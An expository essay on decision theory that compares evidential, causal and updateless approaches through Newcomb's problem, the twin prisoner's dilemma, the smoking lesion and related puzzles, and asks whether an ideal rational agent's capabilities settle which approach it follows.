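# Does an Ideal Rational Agent Need a Decision Theory of Its Own? Causal, Evidential and Updateless Choice, and Whether Capability Settles It

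## Two ways to compute expected utility (1954–1978)

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In the textbook picture, a perfectly rational agent has beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and goals, expressed as numbers (utilities) that measure how much it values each possible outcome. It maximizes expected utility, which means it chooses the act with the highest average utility across its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Theorists often also give this agent unlimited computing power, so that its mistakes cannot come from a shortage of time or memory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the standard view is that an agent's beliefs and its desires or values completely determine what it chooses.

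The rule has more than one reading, so two agents with the same beliefs and goals can compute expected utility differently. They may then choose differently when someone has predicted their choice, or when a copy of them faces the same choice. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that theorists still dispute the correct procedure after they have fixed the beliefs and the utilities. So either being an ideal agent settles how it computes expected utility, or the description of the agent also needs a decision theory, a rule that turns beliefs and goals into a choice. The two oldest candidates are evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). Both go back to a restriction that the statistician Leonard Savage placed on the formula in 1954.

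### Savage, Jeffrey and the student who does not study

Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* illustrates the basic calculation with an umbrella. Someone puts the chance of rain at 30%. Carrying an umbrella is worth 0 to her if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, when it is just a nuisance. Leaving it at home is worth −10 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. The expected utility of taking it is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7, and the expected utility of leaving it is 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3. She should take it, even though she thinks it will probably stay dry.

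The units are utilities rather than money because the same sum can matter more or less depending on a person's situation. Titelbaum gives the example of a traveller with no money, late at night, who needs exactly $1 for the bus. She can sensibly prefer a certain dollar to a coin flip for $2.02, even though the flip pays slightly more on average.

Savage's general formula, for an act A and a list of possible states of the world S₁, S₂ and so on, is

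$$EU_{\text{Savage}}(A)=\sum_i P(S_i)\,u(A \wedge S_i)$$

where the last term is the utility of doing A when the world is in state Sᵢ. The probability of each state is the same whichever act the agent considers. For umbrellas that is fine, since nobody's umbrella affects the weather. But take a student deciding whether to study for an exam, with the numbers from Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*:

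| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 1 | −8 |
| Does not study | 5 | −2 |

Whether she passes or fails, she is better off not having studied. Not studying therefore *dominates* studying, meaning that it is better in every state, and Savage's formula must favour it whatever single probability of passing she uses. The argument fails because studying changes her chance of passing. Savage knew this, and he required that the states in a decision problem be independent of the acts.

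The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), removed the requirement. He worried that real agents might be unable to find a set of states independent of their acts, and he let the probabilities vary with the act instead:

$$EU_{\text{EDT}}(A)=\sum_i P(S_i \mid A)\,u(A \wedge S_i)$$

Here P(Sᵢ | A) is the conditional probability of the state given the act, defined as P(Sᵢ and A) divided by P(A). If the student is 90% confident of passing given that she studies and 20% confident given that she does not, studying scores 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1 and not studying scores 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, so she studies. When the states are independent of the act, P(Sᵢ | A) equals P(Sᵢ) and Jeffrey's formula reduces to Savage's. It therefore looked like a generalization of Savage's formula, with the added appeal that it does not refer to causes.

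Savage's restriction does not specify which kind of independence it requires. According to Schwarz, a state could be *probabilistically* independent of the act, if learning of the act would not change the agent's confidence in the state, or *causally* independent, if the act has no influence on the state. The student's exam result depends on her act in both senses, so we cannot tell from her case which kind of independence matters.

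### Newcomb's problem

A conditional probability measures evidence. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, an observer has more reason to expect heads on the next toss, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second. An agent's own act can also be evidence of something it doesn't cause. Nozick (1969) published a case that depends on this in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb.

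A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has set out two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque. The agent may take only the opaque box, or both. The being put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. The being has already made its prediction and acted on it, and the agent knows all of this.

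| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and that utility is proportional to money. By Jeffrey's formula, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000, and taking both is worth only 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000.

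Yet taking both boxes dominates. Whether or not the money is there, the second row of the table is $1,000 better. Unlike the student's exam result, the contents of the box do not depend causally on anything the agent now does, so the dominance argument cannot be faulted here for the same reason as the student's. Dominance and expected utility maximization, which had seemed equally safe, give opposite answers.

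The repair that became CDT came first in a letter. In 1972, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts, Robert Stalnaker suggested to David Lewis that one should weight outcomes by the probability of a conditional: "if I were to do A, then S would be the case." Gibbard and Harper (1976), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, worked the idea out in a discussion paper that reached print in 1978. Their starting point is that a person weighing a major decision rationally asks, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. In symbols, with the boxed arrow standing for "if … were the case, then … would be",

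$$EU_{\text{CDT}}(A)=\sum_i P(A \mathbin{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} S_i)\,u(A \wedge S_i)$$

In the box problem, the agent's choice does not cause the prediction, so the probability that the million *would be* there if she took one box equals the probability *q* that it is there. The same is true if she takes both. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000*q*, and taking both is worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of *q*, so she doesn't need to know how accurate the predictor is.

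Gibbard and Harper distinguished an act's news value, which is how welcome the news of the act would be, from its efficacy in bringing about what the agent wants. EDT maximizes news value, so it recommends the act you would be happiest to learn you were going to do. CDT recommends the act that would cause the best expected outcome, which maximizes efficacy. Other philosophers soon wrote CDT without conditionals by building the causal facts into the states, and their versions agree with Gibbard and Harper's on Newcomb's problem.

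How good does the predictor have to be before the two theories split? Let *p* be its accuracy. Under EDT the agent takes one box if

$$1{,}000{,}000\,p \;>\; 1{,}000\,p + 1{,}001{,}000\,(1-p)$$

which simplifies to 2,000,000*p* > 1,001,000, or *p* > 0.5005. A predictor that is right 50.05% of the time marks the boundary, which is hardly better than a coin. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave the general form: the threshold is (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If the predictor is better at spotting one kind of chooser than the other, *p* is the average of the two accuracies. The near-infallible being makes the story vivid, but the conflict needs only a weak correlation and a large enough prize. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, argue on these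 grounds that problems of this shape are fairly common, for instance when employers try to guess which employees they can trust.

Philosophers have never agreed on the answer. Nozick, quoted in Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem*, observed that almost everyone finds the solution obvious, but that people divide almost evenly, with many thinking the other half is "just being silly". The article also cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39.0% took both boxes and 31.2% took one.

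Neither formula consistently matches people's intuitions. Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking is harmless and that a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. Schwarz assigns the pleasure of smoking a utility of 1 and cancer a utility of −10, with an 80% chance of cancer given that one smokes and 20% given that one does not. By the evidential formula, smoking scores −7 and abstaining scores −2, so the agent should give up a harmless pleasure merely to avoid bad news about her genes. By the causal formula, smoking is better by 1 whether or not she has the gene. Many people who would leave the thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem reject the evidential formula's recommendation here. Defenders of EDT reply that a realistic smoker would not have those conditional probabilities. They may be right, but their reply concerns only the example's numbers and doesn't change the formula.

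### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Lewis argued that Newcomb's problem depends very little on its predictor, a being that sounds like science fiction. The agent's decision requires only that the million depend on some process that *could* serve to predict her choice, that her choice not influence that process, and that she can take the thousand or leave it. The process may run before, during or after the choice, and nobody has to form a belief about its result. The best such process is simulation, which means putting a replica of the agent in a replica of the situation and watching what it does. The replica could be a duplicate in flesh and blood, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus. It could also be another person in the same predicament, in which case the problem is a prisoner's dilemma.

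In a prisoner's dilemma two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the *twin* prisoner's dilemma the other player is an exact copy of oneself. With simple payoffs, the agent's own results are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +1 | −1 |
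| Defect | +2 | 0 |

The twin's payoffs mirror these. A causal decision theorist reasons that she can't affect what her twin does in another room, and that defecting gains her exactly 1 whatever the twin does. She and her twin both defect, and each gets 0. An evidential decision theorist reasons that an exact copy will do whatever she does, so she will get +1 if she cooperates and 0 if she defects. She and her twin both cooperate, and each gets +1.

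The evidential formula can favor cooperating even with an imperfect copy, but the copy has to be more reliable than the predictor in Newcomb's problem needs to be. If the twin matches the agent's choice with probability *c*, cooperating is worth 2*c* − 1 and defecting is worth 2(1 − *c*), so cooperation wins when *c* exceeds 0.75. Lewis's threshold, (1 + *r*)/2, gives the same number, since defecting gains the agent 1 and her twin's cooperation is worth 2 to her, which makes *r* = 1/2. The two puzzles have the same structure but different stakes. Lewis thought it rational to take the thousand in Newcomb's problem and to defect here, however alike the players are, and he insisted that a person's answers to the two problems should match.

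An exact twin remains a thought experiment for people, but software could actually have one. MacDermott and colleagues describe the twin as an agent with identical source code. They note that other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's code or weights, which gives such systems more reason than humans to expect these situations. The same is true of an ideal agent that is part of the world it reasons about, called an *embedded* agent, because someone could in principle build a copy of whatever physical thing computes its choice.

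### Why the gap is easy to miss

Problems with this structure are called Newcomb-like: the choice correlates with the outcome by some route other than its causal effects. Everitt and colleagues write the two theories in a notation that isolates the route. Let *s* be whatever is already true of the world but hidden from the agent (the contents of the box, the gene), *a* the act, and *e* the result the agent goes on to observe. Then EDT and CDT weight the utility of *e* by, respectively,

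$$P(e \mid a)=\sum_s P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s \mid a)$$

$$P(e \mid do(a))=\sum_s P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

The expression *do(a)*, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that we suppose an outside intervention brings about the act, and so infer nothing about what led to it. The formulas differ only in the last factor, because only an evidential agent treats the act she is considering as evidence about the hidden state.

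The two theories therefore agree whenever the act carries no information about the hidden state, so that P(*s* | *a*) = P(*s*). The umbrella example meets this condition. The exam example does too, on the natural assumption that deciding to study tells the student nothing new about her own ability. Studying is then correlated with passing only through its effect on the result, and the two formulas account for that effect in the factor they share. Most examples used to explain expected utility are like this. Horwich, in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* (online 2022), argues that intuitions about familiar decisions therefore cannot settle which theory is right.

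This is why describing an ideal agent as an expected utility maximizer can seem complete. An observer could watch an agent buy insurance, play chess and carry umbrellas for years without learning which formula it uses. Savage's framework does not specify the formula either. Everitt and colleagues observe that it takes the probabilities of each act's results as given, and that in Newcomb-like problems someone still has to specify whether those probabilities are evidential, causal or of some other kind.

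### A standard for acts and a procedure for agents

Some of the argument over Newcomb's problem mixes two uses of a decision theory. An observer can use it as a *standard* for judging a single act, asking whether it was rational for this agent to take both boxes, given what the agent believed and wanted. A designer can also build it into an agent as a *procedure*, or a person can train herself to follow it. The right theory for one use may not be right for the other, and a causal decision theorist can accept this.

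Suppose an engineer must program a machine today, knowing that tomorrow a predictor with 99% accuracy will read the program and fill the boxes accordingly. Because the choice of program causes the prediction, a purely causal calculation favors building a one-boxing machine, which will bring home $990,000 on average, over a two-boxing machine, which will bring home $11,000. These are the same numbers as in the earlier evidential calculation, but here they measure the effects of the engineer's choice. Once the boxes are filled, causal reasoning still favors taking both, since the machine would get $1,000 more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the same position for people, that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even if taking one box is irrational when the time comes.

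Two people can agree on every number in the problem and still disagree about whether one-boxers are rational, because one is judging the act and the other the kind of agent. The fact that one-boxers end up richer is strong evidence about decision procedures, but part of the dispute is whether it bears at all on the standard for judging acts. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists frequently declare one theory better than another without defining what it means for a theory to perform well, and he thinks this is one likely reason why decades of debate have produced no consensus. He proposes to imagine enforcing a theory on a whole population, as education or policy might, and to judge the theory by how the population fares. This is a clear test of procedures, but a defender of two-boxing as a standard could accept the result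 and keep her view.

### What could fix the theory

If beliefs and goals alone don't determine the choice of formula, something else about an ideal agent might. Researchers since 1978 have focused on three possibilities, which require different kinds of evidence.

Decision theorists usually justify expected utility with a representation theorem, which proves that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if it had probabilities and utilities and maximized expected utility. One such condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. There is some reason to accept these conditions. Titelbaum had a student who violated this one. He preferred restaurants to his own cooking, a friend's cooking to restaurants, and his own cooking to his friend's, so a trader could charge him a small fee for each switch and bring him back to where he began with less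 money. If conditions this compelling were enough to single out one of the two formulas, an agent with coherent preferences would already have a decision theory, and nobody would need to specify one.

*Does reflection fix it?* An ideal agent can also reason about how it chooses. It might find an argument that any rational agent would accept. Or, if it can rewrite itself, it might replace its decision theory for the same reason that the engineer builds a one-boxer. An agent that would not make such a replacement is *reflectively stable*. If all ideal agents ended up with the same stable theory, it would hardly matter which one they started with. The candidates for that theory include more than CDT and EDT. Updateless and functional decision theory, proposed from 2009 onward, have the agent choose a whole plan or the output of its own decision procedure instead of a single act.

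Selection for success can change which decision theory agents follow without persuading them of anything. Other agents may exploit those whose theory leaves them open to losses, learning may reinforce choices that paid, and evolution or AI training may keep the agents that do best. But selection can distinguish EDT from CDT only where Newcomb-like problems arise, because elsewhere both kinds of agent make the same choices and earn the same rewards. The result also depends on what is rewarded and when. Rewarding whole policies after predictors have responded to them favours one-boxing, whereas rewarding single acts with the contents of the boxes held fixed favours taking both boxes for the extra thousand dollars.

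## Why axioms and arguments did not settle the choice (from 1978)

By the end of the 1970s, philosophers had two formulas for expected utility that gave different answers to the same puzzle. Axioms were a natural way to try to choose between the formulas, because a representation theorem might show that coherent preferences lead to only one of them.

### One theorem for both theories

The theorem that bears most directly on this comes from the philosopher James Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). Joyce starts with supposing. To evaluate an act, an agent supposes that she performs it and asks how probable each state is on that supposition. Write P(S ‖ A) for the answer. Both theories then have the same formula:

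$$U(A)=\sum_i P(S_i \,\|\, A)\,u(A \wedge S_i)$$

Coherence requires that an agent's probabilities still obey the usual laws when she supposes something, and that whatever she supposes gets probability 1. More than one way of supposing meets these requirements. The stock example is President Kennedy's murder. If Oswald *did not* shoot him, someone else did, since somebody certainly shot him. Few people would infer that if Oswald *had not* shot him, someone else *would have*. With "did not", we treat the supposition as news and adjust our beliefs about the past to fit it, whereas with "had not" we keep the earlier history fixed and change one event.

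If an agent supposes her acts as if learning of them, P(S ‖ A) is the conditional probability P(S | A), and the formula is EDT's. If she supposes them as changes to a fixed history, the formula is CDT's. Joyce's axioms govern what she prefers and what she thinks more likely under each supposition. He proved that an agent who satisfies them acts as if she had probabilities and utilities and maximized the formula above. The axioms the two theories share don't determine which way she supposes, so deriving either EDT or CDT requires a further condition.

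Newcomb's problem shows why the ordinary conditions do so little to settle the choice between evidential and causal decision theory. An evidential agent and a causal agent rank the two options in opposite orders, but each assigns a single number to each option, and a ranking by numbers cannot be circular. The trader who could drain money from the student with circular tastes in restaurants therefore cannot do the same to either agent, although this argument does not cover a seller who can predict their choices.

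A stronger axiom could separate CDT from EDT. "Prefer any act that is better in every state you do not influence" would rule out one-boxing, but a one-boxer has no reason to accept it, because it is what she denies. Joyce's theorem shows that the familiar axioms are neutral because they leave open which theory is right, though it doesn't rule out a neutral axiom that would settle the choice. Joyce favours CDT but had to argue for it separately, and Sjölander complains that Joyce declared CDT right about Newcomb's problem without formal grounds.

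Even if we agree to suppose in the "had not" manner, the matter may remain open. Terence Horgan argued in two papers, *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's Problem* (1981) and *Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate* (1985), that "if I were to take one box, I would get a million" has two respectable readings. On the usual reading, we hold the past fixed, including the contents of the box. On the other, called backtracking, we hold the predictor's success fixed and let the past differ to match. Two-boxers say the usual reading is the relevant one because the past is not up to the agent, while one-boxers prefer the backtracking one because the predictor almost certainly has succeeded. Horgan concluded that each side defends its reading with a premise the other side has no reason to grant. His diagnosis of the arguments then available is persuasive, but it does not prove that there could be no other arguments.

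### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have a blunter argument. They average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000. If two-boxers are so rational, why are they poor?

Lewis, a two-boxer, used the taunt as the title of a short paper, *"Why Ain'cha Rich?"* (1981). He accepted the figures but denied that they show who is rational. The predictor filled the boxes before anyone chose, so one-boxers and two-boxers faced different opportunities. A two-boxer who went home with $1,000 would have had nothing if he had taken only one box. In Lewis's view, one-boxers get rich because the predictor rewards people it expects to choose irrationally. He did not think this would convert anyone, and he regarded the argument as a standoff.

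The taunt can also apply to evidential agents. In *No Regrets* (2008), Frank Arntzenius describes a long series of baseball games in which the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. Mary must bet on one team before each game. A bet on the Yankees gains her 1 if they win and costs her 2 if they lose, while a bet on the Red Sox gains her 2 or costs her 1. Just before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win the bet. Whichever she hears, betting on the Red Sox is better news, since it gains her 2 instead of 1 if she wins and costs her 1 instead of 2 if she loses. As an evidential agent she therefore always backs the Red Sox, and on average she loses 0.7 per game (0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7). Someone who ignores the predictor and always backs the Yankees, as Arntzenius thinks a causal agent would, gains an average of 0.7 per game.

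An evidentialist can reply that the averages mislead because the Yankees backers hear "you will win" more often. Among all the people who hear "you will win", the Red Sox backers do better, and the same is true among those who hear "you will lose". But this is close to what Lewis said about the boxes. Each side, when the averages go against it, asks us to compare only people who were in the same position. For an evidentialist, people are in the same position when they *know* the same things. For Lewis, they must also have the same money in front of them, whether or not they know about it. We can't use the averages to decide which comparison to make.

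Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, draws a different conclusion. He agrees that evidentialists' riches in Newcomb's problem do not vindicate their theory, because their success does not generalize to other problems. One could instead choose a theory whose followers do well everywhere, which might well be neither EDT nor CDT. But choosing this way assumes that followers' success is the right test of rationality, which Lewis had denied.

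### The smoking lesion and the tickle

The main example used against EDT is the harmless cigarette, usually called the smoking lesion because many versions replace the gene with a lesion. Under EDT, the agent should give up the pleasure of smoking merely to avoid bad news.

Evidentialists answered with the *tickle defence*, which Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. If the gene makes people smoke, it has to do so somehow, and the obvious route is through what they want and believe. An agent who is deliberating can notice her own craving (the "tickle"). Once she has noticed it, she already has the bad news, and whether she then lights the cigarette tells her nothing more about her genes. In symbols,

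$$P(\text{gene} \mid \text{craving, smoke}) = P(\text{gene} \mid \text{craving, abstain})$$

The utilities are still 1 for the pleasure of smoking and −10 for cancer. If the craving puts her chance of cancer at 80%, that chance is the same whether or not she smokes, so smoking scores 1 − 8 = −7 and abstaining scores −8. EDT now recommends smoking, by the same margin of 1 as CDT.

Sjölander's causal model of the case supports the defence. He represents each agent's decision theory and her beliefs about the world as separate variables. If she strictly follows EDT or CDT, those two variables determine her act, so if the lesion affects neither, it cannot influence whether she smokes. The correlation between smoking and the lesion must then come from people who follow neither theory, and it's hard to see why an evidential agent who knows this should treat their medical statistics as evidence about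 herself.

Sjölander nevertheless proves a theorem in favour of CDT. He assumes that agents' beliefs about the relevant averages are correct, and that a person's decision theory affects her welfare only through what it makes her do. Under these assumptions, imposing CDT on a population yields average welfare at least as high as imposing EDT. The proof is sound, but his evidential agents condition on the act alone and use the average for the whole population. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, points out in discussing Newcomb's problem that EDT properly requires an agent to condition on the act *together with everything else she knows*. An agent who did that would include her craving, so the theorem does not cover her.

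Another reply is that the lesion case does not belong with Newcomb's problem. *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) compares a gene that influences choices to a predictor who ensures a correct prediction by interfering with the agent's decision. The paper claims that the two theories, properly qualified, disagree only when the predictor really predicts, so they do not disagree about common-cause examples.

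The tickle defence needs an agent who knows her own desires, which seems fair to assume of an ideal one. It also works against some supposed Newcomb problems. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about a game show whose oracle, Cassandra, is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant says yes, takes both boxes, and finds the opaque box empty. Viger, Hefer and Viger meant to mock two-boxers, but the contestant knows what Cassandra asked and how philosophy students choose, so she can work out that the box is empty before she decides, and EDT then recommends taking both boxes too.

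The tickle defence does not apply to Newcomb's problem as philosophers set it up. Neal spells out the condition that nothing a participant knows while she deliberates, whether it is her home town, her headache or her first inclination, should change how likely she thinks the prediction is to be right, given her choice. This in effect stipulates that there is no tickle. The defence therefore much weakens the medical case and suggests that everyday Newcomb problems are rarer than they look, but the two theories still disagree where the condition holds.

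### Death in Damascus and the Psycho Button

CDT has trouble of its own when the agent's choice is evidence about which choice is best. Gibbard and Harper gave the first well-known case in their founding paper. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death works from an appointment book that lists the city where each person will be. The book is written in advance and is never wrong. The man can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo.

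Let surviving be worth 10 and dying 0, and let *p* be his confidence that he will go to Aleppo. Since the book is never wrong, *p* is also his confidence that Death is waiting there. Going to Aleppo then has a causal expected utility of 10(1 − *p*), and staying in Damascus has 10*p*. Whichever city he leans toward, the other looks safer. An evidential agent expects to die in either city, so he is indifferent.

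Andy Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007) sharpened the difficulty with a case where one option seems plainly wrong. You can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like them gone, unless you are one yourself. You are confident that you are not, but you also think only a psychopath would press the button. The numbers below come from Schwarz's *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, a commentary on a book by the evidentialist Arif Ahmed.

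| | You are a psychopath | You are not |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If *q* is your probability of being a psychopath, pressing is worth 10 − 100*q* by causal reasoning. At *q* = 0.05 that is 5, which beats doing nothing. But most people who hear the case think you should not press the button. EDT implies the same, because given that you press, you are almost certainly a psychopath.

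Richard Jeffrey, the founder of EDT, had already suggested a test in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). A choice is *ratifiable* if it still looks best once one is certain of making it. Jeffrey wanted the test to deliver two-boxing without appealing to causes. Someone certain that she is about to take one box is nearly certain that the million is there, so she expects that she would do $1,000 better by taking both. One-boxing therefore fails the test, and two-boxing passes. But in the button case, both pressing and not pressing fail, because a person who is sure she won't press is also sure she is no psychopath and would do better to press. In Damascus, both cities fail. A rule that tells the agent to pick a ratifiable act therefore gives her no guidance in either case.

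Causal decision theorists found a better reply in the process of deliberation. Brian Skyrms, in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), treated an agent's growing inclination to act as evidence she must take into account before acting. Suppose that pressing and being a psychopath are perfectly correlated, so that *q* equals your probability of pressing. You start at 5%. Pressing looks worth 5, so you become more inclined to press, and therefore more confident that you are a psychopath. If you overshoot to 20%, pressing looks worth −10 and you become less inclined to press. The only equilibrium is 10%, where both options are worth 0. Arntzenius and Joyce defended versions of CDT whose advice applies only when deliberation has reached such an equilibrium.

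Schwarz adds that Egan's description may not fit an ideal agent. If pressing were rational and you knew that you were rational, you would know that you were going to press, so you could not be confident that you were not a psychopath. An agent can be in the state Egan describes only if she believes she is irrational or cannot observe her own deliberation.

Ahmed objects that causal decision theorists are committed to pressing anyway. He imagines a second button that also kills all psychopaths but costs a small fee, and pressing it is no sign that you are a psychopath. Everyone agrees that pressing this button is better than doing nothing. If you had to press one of the two, causal reasoning would favor the original, because it has the same effect without the fee. But if the original is better than the second button, and the second button is better than doing nothing, then surely the original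 is better than doing nothing.

Schwarz replies that the comparisons cannot be combined, because your beliefs about yourself change between them, and so does the value of pressing the original button. When you must press one of the two buttons, you know that as a causal decision theorist you will press the original, so you conclude that you are a psychopath and expect −90. He observes that for the story to make sense, psychopathy would have to correlate strongly with following CDT. When the alternative is to do nothing, you settle on a 10% probability that you are a psychopath, and pressing is worth 0.

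I don't think a reader of Egan's case will find this fully satisfying, and Ahmed's further complaint brings out why.

Ahmed asks how an agent could be 90% sure of doing nothing if she is indifferent between the options. Schwarz compares her to a donkey between two equal stacks of hay, which can settle on one stack and be sure of going there while still finding both equally good. He also suggests that some process below the level of reasoning makes the final selection, so the agent controls her state of indecision but not quite her act. Defenders of CDT can consistently hold this view, but it implies that an agent who ends up pressing has made no mistake, and Egan's readers thought pressing was a mistake.

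Other problems have too many equilibria. Suppose a predictor puts $10 in box A if it expects you to open A, and $1 in box B if it expects you to open B. Either choice is ratifiable. If your initial inclination toward A is *p*, and you trust the predictor completely, A looks worth 10*p* and B looks worth 1 − *p*. If *p* starts below 1/11, deliberation will therefore lead you to choose B, for $1. Schwarz prefers the view that only the best equilibrium is rational, but others accept any equilibrium, or only those that a certain process of deliberation would reach. So "causal decision theory" covers several procedures here, and someone building a causal agent would have to choose one.

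### Trying to satisfy everyone

In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood designed a theory that would recommend both taking two boxes and leaving the button alone. He stayed as close to CDT as he could while accommodating Egan's cases. In each state, the agent compares an act's value with a benchmark, such as the average value of the available acts in that state. She then weights each difference by the probability of the state given the act, as in EDT.

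In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing pays $500 more than the average of the two acts whether or not the million is there, and one-boxing pays $500 less, so she takes both boxes. For the button, this benchmark is −45 if she is a psychopath and 5 if she is not. Suppose she is 95% likely to be a psychopath if she presses and 5% likely if she does not. Pressing scores 0.95 × (−45) + 0.05 × 5 = −42.5, and doing nothing scores 0.05 × 45 + 0.95 × (−5) = −2.5, so she does not press the button.

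However, because the theory's benchmark is an average over the options, adding a terrible option that nobody would take can change which of the others ranks highest. Briggs (2010), in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, argued that some such failure is unavoidable. Briggs takes up Jeffrey's slogan that you should choose for the person you expect to become once you have chosen. Each available act leads to a possible future self who has updated her beliefs after learning that you performed it. A decision theory combines the opinions of these future selves much as an election combines the opinions of voters.

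Two demands on the election seem reasonable. If all the future selves agree that A is better than B, the theory should rank A above B. And only the selves who would result from A or B should have a say in comparing the two, since the others won't exist if you choose between them. Suppose the future selves rank three acts as follows.

| Future self | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| After A | C | A | B |
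| After B | A | B | C |
| After C | B | C | A |

The selves after A and B both rank A above B. Only their opinions count on that question, so the theory must also rank A above B. By the same reasoning, it must rank B above C, because the selves after B and C agree on that, and C above A, because the selves after A and C agree on that. This ranking is circular, so no theory that produces a consistent ranking can always meet both demands.

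EDT violates the demand for unanimity in Newcomb's problem. The self who took one box and the self who took both disagree about whether the million is there, but they agree that taking both boxes would be worth $1,000 more. CDT always respects unanimity. An agent's present beliefs are an average of her future selves' beliefs, weighted by how likely she is to become each of them, so

$$U_{\text{CDT}}(A)=\sum_X P(X)\,U_X(A)$$

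where the sum runs over the acts X that she might perform and U_X(A) is the value that her self after X would give to A. The same formula shows that CDT breaks the other demand, because the self after C gets a vote on whether A is better than B.

The result shows that two conditions conflict, but not that a rational agent needs to satisfy both. A causal decision theorist can say that hypothetical future selves have no special authority over a choice made now. Still, the result gives some reason to stop expecting a formula that fits every intuition. Its practical effect is limited, because in most decisions all the future selves have the same preferences and every plausible theory leads to the same choice.

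### Is there one right answer?

Bales (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism*, proposes that the question may have no determinate answer because "rationally permissible" is vague, as "bald" is. On his view, the term can be made precise in several ways, and EDT and CDT each correspond to one of them. Carrying an umbrella when rain is likely counts as rational on all of them. Whether taking both of Newcomb's boxes is rational depends on which one we use, and no further fact makes one of them correct. This would explain the stalemate, but the stalemate is weak evidence for indeterminacy, since people can also disagree for a long time about a question that has an answer. An agent facing the boxes still has to act, so if Bales is right, something other than the concept of rationality determines whether it takes one or both.

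In *A classification of Newcomb problems and decision theories*, Easwaran sorts the cases without choosing among the verdicts. He classifies problems by their payoff tables and by the causal structure that correlates the act with the state. For example, one act dominates in Newcomb's problem but none does in Damascus, and a gene produces its correlation by a different route than a predictor does. He classifies decision theories by where in the causal chain they imagine an intervention: on the movement of the hand, on the decision behind it, or on the earlier plan or character that produced the decision. If the predictor read the agent's character, intervening on her hand leaves the contents of the box unchanged, while intervening on her character changes them. The classification doesn't prove that any of these points is the right one, but it shows that "causal" reasoning can recommend either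 choice, depending on where in the chain it starts.

Professional opinion has not converged either. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 31.4% favoured taking two boxes, 21.3% favoured taking one, and nearly half gave some other answer, such as being undecided or not knowing the problem well enough. By 2020 the figures were 39.0% and 31.2%, so more people had taken a side but the gap had hardly changed.

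This disagreement counts a little against the idea that ideal agents would converge. If there were a short argument from premises that everyone shares, philosophers would probably have found it in half a century. A lack of computing power doesn't explain the disagreement, since both sides do the sums correctly and agree on the results. But philosophers are not ideal agents, and they could all be missing a difficult argument. It is also unclear whether the survey question is about the rational act or the best disposition to have, so some respondents who gave opposite answers may not disagree. And the survey is evidence only about convergence through argument. Agents that can rewrite themselves, or that others select for their success, might end up with the same theory even if no argument settles the debate.

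### Two attempts from 2026

Neal thinks the debate has lasted so long because people discuss Newcomb's problem without asking how the predictor works. Ahmed had called the problem a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face, and José Luis Bermúdez had challenged philosophers to produce a fully described example. Neal answers with a predictor that needs no exotic technology. It sorts people into categories by their education, health or history, and predicts that each person will do what people in her category have usually done. Groups differ on average in almost everything, so they very likely differ in how they choose here too, and the predictor needs to be right only slightly more than half the time for causal and evidential decision theory to disagree.

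Neal argues that in a concrete case like this, anyone can see that it is rational to take both boxes. He supports the intuition with an "impersonal" version of the problem, meant to connect it with the causal reasoning people use in everyday decisions. It is doubtful that the intuition is as widespread as he hopes, and he provides some of the evidence himself. Nozick had presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but Neal thinks many people would still take one.

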